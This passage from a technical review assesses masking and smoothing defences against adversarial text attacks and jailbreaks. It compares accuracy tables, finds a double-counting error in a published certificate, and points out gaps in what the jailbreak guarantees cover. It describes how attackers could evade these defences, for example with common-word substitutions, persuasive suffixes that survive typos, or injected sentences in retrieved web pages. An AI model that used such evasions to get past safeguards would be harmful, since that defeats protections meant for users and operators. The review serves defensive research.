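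*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces random masks with targeted ones. During training, the method puts mask tokens at the start of each text, as many as 20 percent of the text's length. To classify a new text, it masks the 20 percent of tokens that look most suspicious, which in the main tests are those rarest in the training data. It then classifies the masked text once, with no vote. The table shows average accuracy under four word-level and character-level attacks, with BERT as the classifier.

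| Dataset | No defence | RanMASK | Defensive Dual Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 13.0% | 22.9% | 69.1% |
| AG News | 21.6% | 42.7% | 83.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 8.4% | 35.5% | 80.5% |
| MR film-review sentences | 15.2% | 20.6% | 62.5% |

The lead over RanMASK is large, but Yang and colleagues took most of the results for other defences from earlier papers, and test conditions vary. They list RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB as 22.0 percent, while Huang and colleagues measured 53.0 percent with a different classifier and a time limit.

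The defence depends on finding the changed words. Under TextFooler, it masked 89 percent of the changed tokens on IMDB and 63 percent on MR, where accuracy after the attack was only 55.2 percent. Most of the tokens it masked on IMDB had not been changed, but masking them did little harm. Masking around 20 percent of tokens usually worked best, and accuracy fell when the method masked more than 30 percent. An attacker who knew the rule could choose common words, or change more words than the defender is willing to mask.

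Yang and colleagues prove that masking a changed word brings the model's summary of a text closer to that of the original on average, assuming the summary is uniformly distributed over a certain region. The theorem doesn't provide a certificate, because a smaller average distance can't rule out a wrong label on a particular text.

They also adapted the method to general-purpose language models by instructing them to find and mask suspicious words before classifying the text. GPT-3.5's accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rose from 70.9 to 89.9 percent. Each test used 100 texts, so smaller gains on some other datasets could be due to chance.

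### Search systems and chat models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, apply random masking to search. They report that more than 20 percent of the documents in the top ten are certified against changes to up to 30 percent of their content. That is far beyond what CERT-ED achieves, and the proof appears to contain an error. It limits the rise in a document's average relevance score to

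α · β · Δ,

where Δ is the chance that a copy shows at least one edit, β is the average score of the altered text and α is 1 ÷ C(T, k), the probability of any one mask for a document of T words. The average already takes the probability of each mask into account, so α counts it twice.

The problem appears in a two-word document where each mask leaves one word visible and the attacker replaces one word. If the copy showing the new word scores 1 and every other copy scores 0, the average score rises from 0 to 0.5. In the formula, α and Δ are both 0.5 and β is at most 1, so the limit is 0.25 or lower. The error is much larger with longer texts. A 58-word passage, the average in their data, has more than 40 million possible masks if six words stay visible. The published sizes therefore aren't valid guarantees. The defence may still be useful, since it cut the success rate of the PRADA word-substitution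 attack from 57.4 to 16.7 percent.

Some guarantees for chat models depend on an assumption about the attack as well as a limit on its size. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers a request followed by an adversarial suffix that is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. Unreadable strings may behave this way, but a persuasive sentence can still work with a few typos. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the condition by allowing a small probability, ε, estimated from data, that an attack still works after k changes. This guarantee is more realistic, but it holds only for attacks that behave like the ones in the data.

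Two papers from May 2026 extend the theory of voting defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* analyses the general method and applies it to chat models without access to their internals. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* addresses attacks that combine different kinds of perturbation.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) guarantees robustness only against edits to the user's query. Its defense randomly removes parts of the query but keeps the application's own instructions and the chat template intact, since the application can't work without them. This is enough when the attacker controls only the query. But if the application also places web pages or other outside documents in the fixed part of the prompt, the guarantee doesn't cover an adversarial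 sentence in one of them.
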